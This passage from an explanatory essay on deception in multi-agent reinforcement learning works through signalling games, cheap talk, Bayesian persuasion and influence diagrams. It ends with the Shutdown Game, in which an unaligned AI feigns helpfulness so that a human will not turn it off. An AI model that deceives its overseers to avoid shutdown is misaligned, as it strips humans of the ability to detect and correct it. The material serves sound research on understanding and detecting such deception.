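# Deception and manipulation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the incentive to influence other agents

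## Learning agents, deception, and a small game that shows both

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains two or more artificial agents by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward. Since an agent's reward usually depends on what the other agents do, it can often gain by influencing them, including by misleading them. Game-playing systems already do this. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites poker programs that misled human and machine opponents (in reports from 2019 and 2024) and AlphaStar, a 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II, which showed false troop positions while hiding its real attack.

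Researchers disagree about when training produces deceptive or manipulative behaviour. Some basic vocabulary and a game small enough to solve on paper make the disagreement easier to follow.

### How several agents learn at once

A reward is a number that the environment returns after an agent acts. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and training changes the policy to increase total reward. Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim of MARL as finding optimal policies for two or more agents in a shared environment. Which policy is best for one agent depends on the policies of the others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem if every other agent's policy is fixed. This is no longer true if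 the others keep learning, because the same action can earn a different reward after their policies change.

Many of these environments are also partially observable, meaning that each agent sees only part of the true state. In the model of cooperative agents in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024), each agent's policy takes as input only that agent's own history of actions and observations. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. An agent has to infer what it has not seen, partly from what the other agents do. A poker player, for example, judges the strength of an opponent's hand from the size of the bet. The opponent can deceive the player because the opponent chooses how much to bet.

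Designers also have to decide how much information the learning algorithm may use. Under independent learning, each agent trains on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, which Amato describes as the most common arrangement, the algorithm may use anything during training, including the hidden state and the other agents' policies, but each finished agent acts only on its own observations. An agent may therefore not know another's cards when it plays, even though the training software had access to every hand. This arrangement fits cooperative teams most naturally. For competitive games, a common choice is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as agents improving by playing against current or past versions of themselves, or against other agents that are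 also changing.

Two concepts from game theory help describe where such training might settle. A best response is a policy that earns an agent at least as much as any other policy would, given the other agents' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual example, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both agents would earn more if both cooperated.

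A game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and training does not reliably reach any of them. In matching pennies, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. Garrido-Merchán notes that learners limited to deterministic policies will cycle in this game for as long as training lasts. A more general result covers learning rules that do as well in the long run as the best single action would have done in hindsight. If every agent uses such a rule, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition in which no agent could do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. A proof that deception is an equilibrium therefore shows that training could stop there, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

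### Lying, concealing, bluffing, deceiving, manipulating

Everyday words for misleading someone overlap in meaning, so it helps to define them with specific examples. Suppose agents can move around a map, see only part of it, and send each other messages.

- Lying, on what *Lying and Deception* gives as the standard philosophical definition, is saying something one believes to be false with the intent to deceive. An agent sees food to the east and sends the message "food to the west".
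- Concealment is keeping back something one knows. The same agent sees the food and sends no message.
- Bluffing is a show of more strength than one has. A poker player with a poor hand raises the bet so that the others will fold. Nobody has stated anything false.
- Deception, in a broad sense, is causing another agent to act on a falsehood, by whatever means. An agent runs towards the west exit until its pursuer commits to that side, then doubles back and leaves by the east.
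- Manipulation is steering another agent's decisions or learning for one's own gain, with or without a false belief. An agent blocks a rival's path each time the rival nears the river, until the rival learns to stay away. The rival believes nothing false, since the way to the river really does close whenever it comes near.

The boundaries of these categories are disputed. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and treats withholding information separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists as an open question whether deceiving must create a false belief or whether preventing a true one is enough. The requirement of intent is the hardest to apply to artificial agents. Narrower definitions require both intent and that the deceiver does not believe the falsehood, while broader ones require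 neither.

Even a broad definition of deception has to exclude error. A badly trained agent that sends wrong messages at random misleads its partners without deceiving them. Chen and colleagues look for three signs that a false signal is strategic: it becomes more likely as the reward for sending it rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes the receiver's beliefs and actions in ways that benefit the sender.

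"Manipulation" also has a narrower technical meaning in work on game graphs, which are diagrams of who decides what, on what information, and for what payoff. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, identified four patterns of reasoning. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, use "manipulation" for the pattern in which one agent gets another to do what it wants by affecting the other's payoff. An agent that openly charges a toll at a bridge so that others take the long way round manipulates them in this sense. Sending a false signal about what lies across the bridge counts as signalling instead.

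### The war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, designed a game with one decision per player in which the most profitable policy is a bluff. It is a signalling game: one player has a private type, and the other must act without knowing it. (The family is an old one. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, adapted a close relative, the Wimp-Surly game of Cho and Kreps, to the case of an AI system that a human may shut down.)

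In the game, a signaller tries to affect a target's decision and may mislead the target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its own type, but the target knows only these probabilities. The signaller moves first and either defends or retreats. The target sees this move, then attacks or holds back.

The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 if it took the action that its type prefers, which is defending for a strong signaller and retreating for a weak one. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. That makes eight possible outcomes:

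| Signaller's type | Signaller's move | Target's move | Signaller gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defend | Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Defend | Attack | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Retreat | Hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreat | Attack | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | Hold back | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Defend | Attack | 0 | 1 |
| Weak | Retreat | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreat | Attack | 1 | 1 |

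Suppose first that the signaller plays honestly, defending when strong and retreating when weak. Its move then gives its type away, and the target's best response is to attack if and only if it sees a retreat. A strong signaller gets 3 and a weak one gets 1, so the averages are:

- signaller: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8
- target: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0

Now let the signaller defend regardless of type, while the target keeps the same policy. The strong signaller still gets 3. The weak one gives up the 1 it would have had for retreating but escapes the attack, which is worth 2, so it ends with 2 instead of 1:

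- signaller: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9
- target: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The difference looks small because the bluff changes only one game in ten. In that game, it doubles the signaller's payoff and leaves the target with nothing.

The bluff is an equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its policy alone. If every signaller defends, a defence carries no information, and the chance that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. Holding back earns the target 0.9 on average, compared with 0.1 for attacking, so it does best by holding back even if it knows that weak signallers bluff. The target attacks any signaller that retreats, so a strong signaller would drop from 3 to 0 by retreating, and a weak one from 2 to 1.

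Honest play fails the same test, because a weak signaller gains by switching to defence. Game theorists would call honest play separating, because each type sends a different signal, and would call the bluff pooling, because both types send the same one. Garrido-Merchán explains that a separating equilibrium requires a signal that lowers the low type's payoff enough to stop it from wanting to imitate the high type. Here, defending takes 1 from a weak signaller's payoff but prevents a loss of 2, so it imitates the high type.

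The bluff depends on a threat that the target never carries out. Once every signaller defends, the target's reward no longer depends on how it would respond to a retreat, but the signaller's choice still does. Let *q* be the probability that the target attacks after a retreat. A weak signaller that retreats expects 1 + 2(1 − *q*), which is more than the 2 it gets from defending whenever *q* is below one half. If the target never attacked, an honest signaller would earn 3 in every game, but the target would then gain by attacking those that retreat, and the weak signaller would have reason to bluff again. Two agents learning side by side could in principle repeat this cycle, since the target gets no practice at responding to a retreat while nobody retreats.

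In a second pooling equilibrium, both types retreat and the target attacks anyone who defends. The signaller's expected payoff is then only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. This equilibrium requires the target to treat a defence as a sign of weakness, which is hard to justify because a weak signaller already gets its maximum of 3 by retreating and would get less by defending.

Sahbane and colleagues avoided these complications by fixing the target's policy at "attack if and only if the signaller retreats" and training only the signaller, using a minimal form of reinforcement learning in which it played several games with random types and policies. Without any safeguard, the signaller learned the bluff. This is fairly weak evidence about learning, for reasons given in the paper. The game lasts one step, the target never adapts, and anyone can find the best policy without training. The result is more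 useful as a clean example, because the payoffs contain no bonus for causing false beliefs. They reward the signaller for avoiding attack and for doing what suits its type, and the bluff follows from those two terms and the target's ignorance.

A weak signaller that defends has not lied, because the game has no statements in it. It has deceived the target in the broad sense, because the target acts as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had known the truth. Sahbane and colleagues argue that the bluff also meets a stricter definition of deception, one that requires intention. The signaller has manipulated the target in the ordinary sense but not in Antos and Pfeffer's, because the target's payoff depends on the signaller's type and the target's own move, but not on the signaller's move.

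Three accounts of when agents learn to deceive each start from a different feature of this game. In the first, the cause is information asymmetry. The signaller knows its type and the target does not, and if the target could see the type, the signaller would have nothing to bluff about. The second starts from influence, because the signaller gains by changing the target's decision and can do so by misrepresenting its type. In the third, deception requires a model of what the other agent believes, which a signaller may well lack if it has only learned by trial and error that defending earns reward. The accounts differ on whether rewarding agents for influencing one another produces cooperation or manipulation, and on whether the task reward alone is enough to produce deception. They also have different implications for language models that play games of bluff and hidden allegiance, and for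 whether a policy that misleads without intending to should count as deceptive. The practical disagreement is over whether a designer can remove the incentive to deceive while leaving agents able to influence each other in useful ways, such as teaching or coordinating.

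## The view that deception pays when one agent knows more than another

The information account sets three conditions for deception to pay: the signaller has information that the target lacks, the two want different decisions, and the target cannot check whether the signal is true. The account's main attraction is that all three are facts about the game, so a designer can look for them before training anything, without first settling whether the agents have beliefs or intentions.

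### Removing one condition at a time

In the war game, a weak signaller defends in order to pass for a strong one. It gives up 1 to avoid an attack that would cost it 2. Changing the rules shows how much each condition matters:

- If the target sees the signaller's type, it attacks weak signallers and spares strong ones whatever they do. A weak signaller gets 1 by retreating and 0 by defending, so a bluff only loses it 1.
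- If both players want the same decision, the weak signaller has no reason to hide. Suppose the signaller earns its 2 whenever the target chooses correctly, instead of whenever the target holds back. A weak signaller then gets 3 by retreating honestly and 0 by bluffing.
- If the target can check, the result depends on how often. Suppose it discovers the type with probability *c* before it chooses. A weak signaller that defends expects 2(1 − *c*), against 1 for retreating, so the bluff stops paying once *c* passes one half.

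Ward and colleagues proved that, in their framework, an agent has no incentive to signal a fact to a target that already observes it at every decision. Without an incentive to signal the fact, the agent has no incentive to deceive the target about it.

The three conditions are not quite sufficient, because deception also depends on what the signaller gives up by bluffing. Suppose escaping an attack is worth *v* instead of 2. A weak signaller gets at least 1 by retreating and at most *v* by defending. If *v* is below 1, it retreats whatever the target does, and a strong signaller defends for the same kind of reason. The signaller still has private information, wants a different decision from the target, and faces no check, but it is honest because lying would lower its payoff.

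### When most signallers are weak

In the original game, nine in ten signallers were strong, which made bluffing easy because the target did best to hold back even if it learned nothing from a defence. When only three in ten are strong, the target would attack if every signaller defended, so weak signallers would do better to retreat. But if only strong signallers defended, the target would trust a defence, and weak signallers would do better to bluff. Neither pattern is stable, so the equilibrium must involve random choices.

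Let *b* be the probability that a weak signaller defends, and *h* the probability that the target holds back when it sees a defence. Strong signallers always defend, so only weak ones retreat, and the target attacks any signaller that retreats.

1. The target randomises only if attacking and holding back earn it the same. After a defence, this requires strong and weak signallers to be equally common among those defending: 0.3 = 0.7*b*, which gives *b* = 3/7.
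2. A weak signaller randomises only if its two moves earn it the same. Retreating brings 1 and defending brings 2*h*, which gives *h* = 1/2.
3. A strong signaller expects 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2 from defending and 0 from retreating, so it has no wish to change.

Each player's mixture depends on the other player's payoffs rather than its own, so raising the value of escaping attack from 2 to 4 doesn't change how often weak signallers bluff. Instead, the target adjusts by holding back after only a quarter of defences. In general, weak signallers bluff at a rate of *p*/(1 − *p*) when the proportion *p* of strong signallers is below one half, and every time when it is above one half.

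The signaller averages 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 in this equilibrium. If it could commit to honesty and the target knew this, it would average 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. Being able to bluff makes the signaller worse off here, because weak signallers' bluffs make the target suspicious of strong ones, whose average payoff falls from 3 to 2.

### Messages that cost nothing

Defending lowers a weak signaller's payoff, which is why the move can carry information, but talk usually lowers the sender's payoff less. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) takes three properties of "cheap talk" from the economists Farrell and Rabin: messages do not directly lower the sender's payoff, do not commit it to anything, and have no built-in link to what it does, so the sender can lie.

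The war game becomes cheap talk if the signaller no longer receives the payoff of 1 for its preferred move. Both types then want only to avoid attack. Both will send any message that persuades the target to hold back, so the target learns nothing from it. Cheap talk can therefore inform the target only if signallers with different information want different responses.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests overlap in part. A sender knows a number and sends a message about it, and a receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria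 exist. They supplied a correct proof, and the theorem stands.)

In the standard example, a number *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants its action to equal *x*, while the sender wants it to equal *x* + *b*, where the constant *b* is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and its ideal. If the receiver knows only which interval *x* lies in, its best action is the midpoint of that interval.

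A sender whose number lies on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or the boundary would move. Its ideal action, the boundary plus *b*, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one length *U*, this halfway point is (*U* − *L*)/4 above the boundary, so *U* = *L* + 4*b*. Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it, and *n* such intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) < 1.

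With a bias of 0.05, at most three intervals fit. Their boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the receiver chooses about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on which interval the sender reports. With a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two intervals fit, so the sender's messages convey no information. At every level of bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages.

Higher intervals are wider because the sender always wants to exaggerate upwards, so a claim that the number is large has to be vaguer to be believable. But nobody in this equilibrium believes anything false, because the receiver knows which values lie behind each message and acts on that knowledge. Here the conflict of interest destroys information without producing deception, a less alarming result than the information account seems to predict.

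Cheap talk and costly signaling differ in degree. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a sender who can use both messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and messages in which misreporting directly lowers it. As that loss shrinks, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to that of pure cheap talk.

### Choosing the evidence in advance

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes both cases from a third, in which one party commits in advance to a policy for releasing information. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. He adds that all three appear in multi-agent reinforcement learning, though usually not by name.

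*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and counts both kinds of mistake equally. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) and must by law report the outcome fully and honestly.

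With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60%. She does this even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

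The figure 3/7 is the same as in the war game with three strong signallers in ten, because both calculations find the most false positives a rational target will tolerate. The outcomes differ because the prosecutor is committed to a fixed investigation and an honest report. In the war game, the target sees a defence 60% of the time but holds back in only half of those cases, or 30% of games. If it held back every time, weak signallers would respond by always defending. The prosecutor cannot respond in this way and therefore succeeds 60% of the time, twice as often as signallers in the war game.

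In their general model, Kamenica and Gentzkow found that the sender gains from persuasion if the receiver would not already take the sender's preferred action and would not change her action after a slight change in belief. They also found that the sender may communicate less when the two parties' preferences are closer, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's example a smaller bias allows more messages.

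The commitment need not be complete. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender whose official report is binding only with some probability, and who otherwise picks the message. Suppose the prosecutor's office replaces the result with a report of guilt in a fraction *t* of cases. If *t* is at most 3/7, the prosecutor can compensate by making the official investigation more accurate, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. If *t* is above 3/7, a report of guilt is too unreliable even when the official investigation is perfect, and the judge convicts nobody.

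This kind of persuasion also requires the sender to know the receiver's initial beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is, facing a judge who does. A small error can stop convictions altogether. If only 25% of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor still flags 3/7 of the innocent, a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 0.44, which is too low for the judge to convict. An artificial agent that learns to persuade by trial and error is in roughly the prosecutor's position, except that it can observe its failures and try again.

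The prosecutor example also shows that the information account, as usually put, is too narrow, because the prosecutor does not know who is guilty when choosing the investigation. Ward and colleagues give a starker case. An AI system in a nuclear command can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. It wants to prevent any launch, while the human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. If an attack is more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the system passes it on. If an attack is less likely, the human would do nothing without the report, so the system withholds it. On their definition, the system then has an incentive to deceive the human about something it does not know itself. The account still holds if it requires only that the target is ignorant and that the signaller controls what the target finds out, not that the signaller knows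 more.

### How far a rational target can be fooled

A sender's ability to deceive is limited when the receiver knows how the sender produces evidence and applies Bayes's rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no evidence the sender arranges can then shift the average of the receiver's beliefs, although it can spread them out. The judge, for example, initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. She sees a flag 60% of the time, and a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 0.5 and an unflagged one with probability 0. Her belief therefore still averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

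So a fully rational target is not fooled on average. The bluff in the original war game deceives the target one time in ten, but the target estimates the odds correctly and its policy contains no mistake.

Such a target can always ignore the signal, so deception can take away the benefit of being informed but cannot lower the target's payoff any further. Bluffing in the war game reduces the payoff to this minimum, which is 0.9 when nine in ten signallers are strong and 0.7 when three in ten are. The target would earn the same 0.7 by always attacking. Ward and colleagues proved that if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision, the target does best when the signaller is truthful.

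A target can do worse than this only if its picture of the signaller is wrong. The table compares four situations in the war game with three strong signallers in ten:

| Situation | Signaller's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest signaller, trusting target | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Equilibrium without commitment | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Signaller commits to bluffing 3/7 of the time when weak, and the target holds back after every defence | 1.9 | 0.7 |
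| Signaller always defends, and the target still believes it is honest | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The last row is the best for the signaller and the only one in which the target would do better by ignoring the signal. It requires a target that learned to trust defences when they were honest and has not adapted since. Economic theory normally rules this out by assuming equilibrium, but it is common in multi-agent learning because one agent may adapt faster than another. The fixed target that Sahbane and colleagues used would have produced the last row if only three in ten signallers had been strong.

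The two sides may also start from different beliefs about how common each type is. In an example from Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, a politician designs a policy experiment to get more effort out of a bureaucrat. No experiment helps the politician if the two start from the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, the bureaucrat still expects the evidence to leave his or her beliefs unchanged on average, but the politician may expect it to move them in a particular direction. Targets who reason coarsely, lumping together situations that they should tell apart, create further opportunities for deception.

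### What learning agents do with private information

In theory, communication should decrease as interests diverge, and experiments with learning agents broadly support this. Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, trained a sender and a receiver whose preferred actions were points on a circle. The angle between them measured the conflict, from 0° (identical interests) to 180° (opposite interests). With standard learning algorithms, the agents learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, but communication decreased as the angle grew and was negligible at 120°.

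They also warn against equating communication with influence, because a message can change what the receiver does without benefiting the receiver, which they count as manipulation. Manipulation is hard to sustain through a channel whose messages don't directly affect payoffs, since a receiver that loses by listening can learn to stop. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) likewise suggests that meaningful communication might emerge among cooperating agents but not in a fully competitive or manipulative setting. Lies sent through such a channel therefore depend on the channel being useful to the receiver some of the time. Poker players can bluff despite having completely opposed interests because a bet puts money at risk and changes the payoffs, so an opponent cannot simply ignore it.

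Agents also have a reason to keep quiet when opponents can overhear them. In a chase game from *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), predators learned to tell each other which prey they were after. In one version, they scored −17.6 with a private channel, −24.0 when the prey could overhear, and −43.6 with no channel. In another, being overheard removed nearly all the benefit of communicating. The predators had learned a working code in both versions, so the loss came from the prey acting on what it heard.

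More recent work complicates the prediction that bias destroys information. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) put a learning sender into Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender uses tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff in each state and favours messages with higher estimates. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and always responds optimally to it.

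With no bias, the sender learned to communicate even from a starting policy that conveyed nothing. If one message becomes slightly more common in one state, the receiver's response to it moves slightly towards that state. This raises the sender's reward there, so the sender uses the message there more often. In 1,000 simulated runs with 21 possible states, the players reached between 98.0% and 99.5% of the gain available from full disclosure. Calvano and colleagues also proved that 98% is a lower bound for stable outcomes in this case.

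The agents never settled on full disclosure, even when the sender began training with it. A learner has to try random messages now and then, and a receiver that knows this discounts what it hears. The sender then gains by exaggerating to offset the discount, and its messages about extreme states become hard to tell apart. This exaggeration arises even without a conflict of interest, so an inflated signal may not be an attempt to deceive.

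Calvano and colleagues showed that no outcome is stable when the sender is biased, including the interval equilibria that Crawford and Sobel described in 1982. In simulations, the sender typically used one message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, it came close to revealing each state, but kept changing which message stood for which state. A sender in one state gains by using the message that currently stands for the next state up, the receiver adjusts, and the sender then exaggerates again. Both players nevertheless did better than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. Calvano and colleagues also mention simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both players learned and the sender conveyed a substantial amount of information.

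*Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011), an older paper, points to the opposite conclusion. In its model, both players repeatedly switch to their best responses, and under some conditions exactly one equilibrium is stable. If the sender is biased upwards at the top of the range, that equilibrium has the largest possible number of distinct actions. Whether communication between biased agents stabilises therefore seems to depend on how they learn as well as on what they want. Since the receiver in the 2026 model always knows the sender's current policy, it can never end up in the last row of the table. The model measures how much information is still communicated despite a conflict of interest, but a receiver that learns more slowly than the sender could fare much worse.

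An agent can also give information away by acting. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice that knows which of two goals carries the reward. A second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. They added a term to Alice's training objective:

*J* = expected reward + β × *I*(action; goal | state)

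Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much Alice's choice of action in a given state reveals about her goal. It is zero if she acts the same way whatever her goal is. A positive β rewards her for revealing her goal through her actions, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it. Alice trains without Bob and without any model of him.

In a five-by-five grid with goals in the two top corners, the readable Alice headed sideways towards her corner from her first move. The unreadable Alice went straight up for as long as she could before turning, which added no steps to her route. Bob, trained afterwards, took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it.

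In a second game by Strouse and colleagues, each agent needed a key to enter a door. Alice could take either the key for her door or a master key, which opened both doors and so hid her goal, but lay on a longer route. Bob had the shorter path, so he would win if he learned the goal early. When Alice was rewarded for hiding her goal, she took the longer route in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her in much less than half of episodes. Without that reward, she always took the shortest path, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode.

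Alice learned to conceal her goal. She cannot learn to mislead consistently from the penalty on mutual information, because if she always set off towards the wrong corner, anyone who knew her habit could read her perfectly. Universal bluffing in the war game also conceals information, revealing nothing about the signaller's type, whereas honest play reveals 0.47 bits per game.

The information account does not easily explain the behaviour of an ordinary Alice, trained with β at zero. She knew the goal and Bob did not, and their interests conflicted in a race, yet she did not learn to take the master key. Nothing Bob did could affect her reward while she was training.

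## The view that deception follows from an incentive to influence another's decision

Under ordinary training, Alice had no incentive to influence Bob, so she had no reason to affect what he inferred from her route. On the influence account, private information makes an agent able to deceive, but its incentive to do so comes from the effect of another agent's decision on its payoff.

Researchers have formalized this view by representing games as graphs and tracing how one agent's choice can affect another agent's decision and, through it, the first agent's payoff. Ward and colleagues used such graphs to define an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. Their definition is broader than the view because it also covers agents that gain nothing from the target's mistake.

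### How to read a multi-agent influence diagram

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) in 2001. It has three kinds of node. Chance nodes (usually circles) stand for facts that no agent chooses. Decision nodes (rectangles) and utility nodes (diamonds) each belong to a particular agent. Arrows connect the nodes and never form a loop. An arrow into a chance or utility node shows what that node's value depends on. An arrow into a decision node shows that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before deciding.

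The MAID for the war game has five nodes: the signaller's type, two decisions and two payoffs. Its arrows are:

- from the type to the signaller's decision (the signaller sees its type) and to both payoffs
- from the signaller's decision to the target's decision (the target sees the move) and to the signaller's payoff
- from the target's decision to both payoffs

The target cannot see the type, so the diagram has no arrow from the type to the target's decision. It also has no arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's payoff, so the signaller's decision affects that payoff only by changing the target's decision.

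Adding probabilities and payoffs to the diagram turns it into what Ward and colleagues call a multi-agent influence model. The model doesn't include probabilities for the decision nodes, because those come from the agents' policies. Once every agent has a policy, one can calculate the probability of each outcome and each agent's expected payoff.

### Four reasons to care about a choice

Pfeffer and Gal found that an agent has a reason to prefer one action to another only if the graph contains at least one of four patterns, each made up of paths. Antos and Pfeffer turned these patterns into tests that a program can run.

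The simplest pattern is direct effect, which requires a path of arrows from an agent's decision to that agent's payoff that does not pass through another decision. A weak signaller in the war game has this reason to retreat, because retreating earns it a payoff of 1 whatever the target does.

In the other three patterns, agent A gains by way of agent B. They all need a path from A's decision to B's decision and another from B's decision to A's payoff, but they differ in why B would respond to A:

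- Manipulation needs a path from A's decision to B's payoff that avoids B's decision. A changes which action is best for B, as the agent charging a toll at the bridge does.
- Signalling needs a variable upstream of A's decision that bears on both agents' payoffs. B can then learn about the variable from what A does. If B already observes the variable, this pattern disappears.
- Revealing or denying needs A's decision to affect something that B observes and that also depends on a variable B cares about. A controls how well B can see the variable, and need not have seen it itself.

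The signaller in the war game has two of these reasons, direct effect and signalling, and they pull a weak signaller in opposite directions.

Pfeffer and Gal proved that the list of four patterns is complete if all agents use well-distinguishing strategies, which never vary the action according to information that is irrelevant to the decision. Under this assumption, every motivated decision fits at least one of the patterns. A decision is motivated if, given some information that the agent might have, two of the agent's actions have different expected payoffs. The assumption is fairly mild, because every game has at least one Nash equilibrium that satisfies it. If a pattern is present, some set of probabilities and payoffs makes the agent care about its choice, but others may not. The graph alone can therefore show that an agent has no reason to signal, but showing that it has one also requires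 the probabilities and payoffs.

*Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example that shows what the assumption leaves out. The original has a third player, who does not affect the point and is omitted here. Player B wins $30 for correctly guessing whether a hidden card is high, medium or low. Player A sees the card and may tell B what it is, truthfully or not. But A earns $10, $5 or $1 when B guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is. Since A always wants B to guess high, its message carries no information. B might as well guess at random, which earns A $5.33 on average.

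The game also has an equilibrium in which A always says "high" and B always believes it. B is right one time in three whether or not it believes A, so it loses nothing by doing so, while A now gets $10 every time. Well-distinguishing strategies exclude this equilibrium because B is reacting to a message that carries no information. Yet A deceives B, in the broad sense, in two games out of three. A learning agent could easily come to behave as B does, since stopping would not increase its reward.

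The signalling pattern does not separate honest signals from dishonest ones. In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, Antos and Pfeffer had people play a repeated board game in which one player, the principal, could give coloured chips to another, the agent. Some agents scored for moving towards a goal, which also helped the principal, and others scored for hoarding chips. Goal-seeking agents gained by revealing their type early, while hoarders gained by avoiding behaviour that would reveal theirs, such as never moving. The graph assigns the same signalling pattern to both. Players who chose to use advice based on the four patterns scored 37% higher than the rest. But the rest included people who were offered the advice and declined it, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to use it and those who didn't.

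The patterns can still narrow where to look for deception. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends them to games whose players start from different beliefs. Its example is an intelligence agency that may contain two members working to subvert it. Members whose position in the reporting chain gives them a manipulation, signalling or revealing pattern deserve more suspicion, and the paths show which information each could have fabricated. This analysis doesn't require exact payoffs.

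### From influence to deception in the Shutdown Game

Ward and colleagues defined deception by comparing a game with slightly different versions of it. Their main example is the Shutdown Game. An AI is either aligned with human preferences or unaligned, with equal probability, and it knows which. It chooses whether to help humans. A human sees that choice, but not the AI's type, and either leaves the AI on or shuts it down.

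The AI gets 10 if it stays on and −10 if the human shuts it down. An aligned AI also gets 1 for helping and −1 for not helping, and these payoffs are reversed for an unaligned AI. The human gets 1 for leaving an aligned AI on or shutting an unaligned one down, and −1 for either mistake.

Suppose the human shuts down any AI that does not help. The table compares two policies for the AI:

| AI's policy | Aligned AI gets | Unaligned AI gets | AI's average | Human's average |
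|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help only if aligned | 11 | −9 | 1 | 1 |
| Always help | 11 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

An unaligned AI that shows its type gets 1 for acting in character and −10 for being turned off, a total of −9. If it helps instead, it gets −1 for acting out of character and 10 for staying on, a total of 9. The human's expected payoff then falls from 1 to 0, because the human leaves every AI on and half of them are unaligned.

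The second row is barely a Nash equilibrium, because when every AI helps, the human averages 0 whether it leaves them on or shuts them all down. If aligned AIs were even slightly in the minority, the human would prefer to shut them all down, and always helping would no longer work. With 40% aligned, the method used for the war game gives an equilibrium in which two-thirds of unaligned AIs help and the human leaves on only one helper in ten. An aligned AI then expects −7, compared with 11 if unaligned AIs were honest.

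Starting from the equilibrium in which every AI helps, Ward and colleagues' definition of deception takes three steps:

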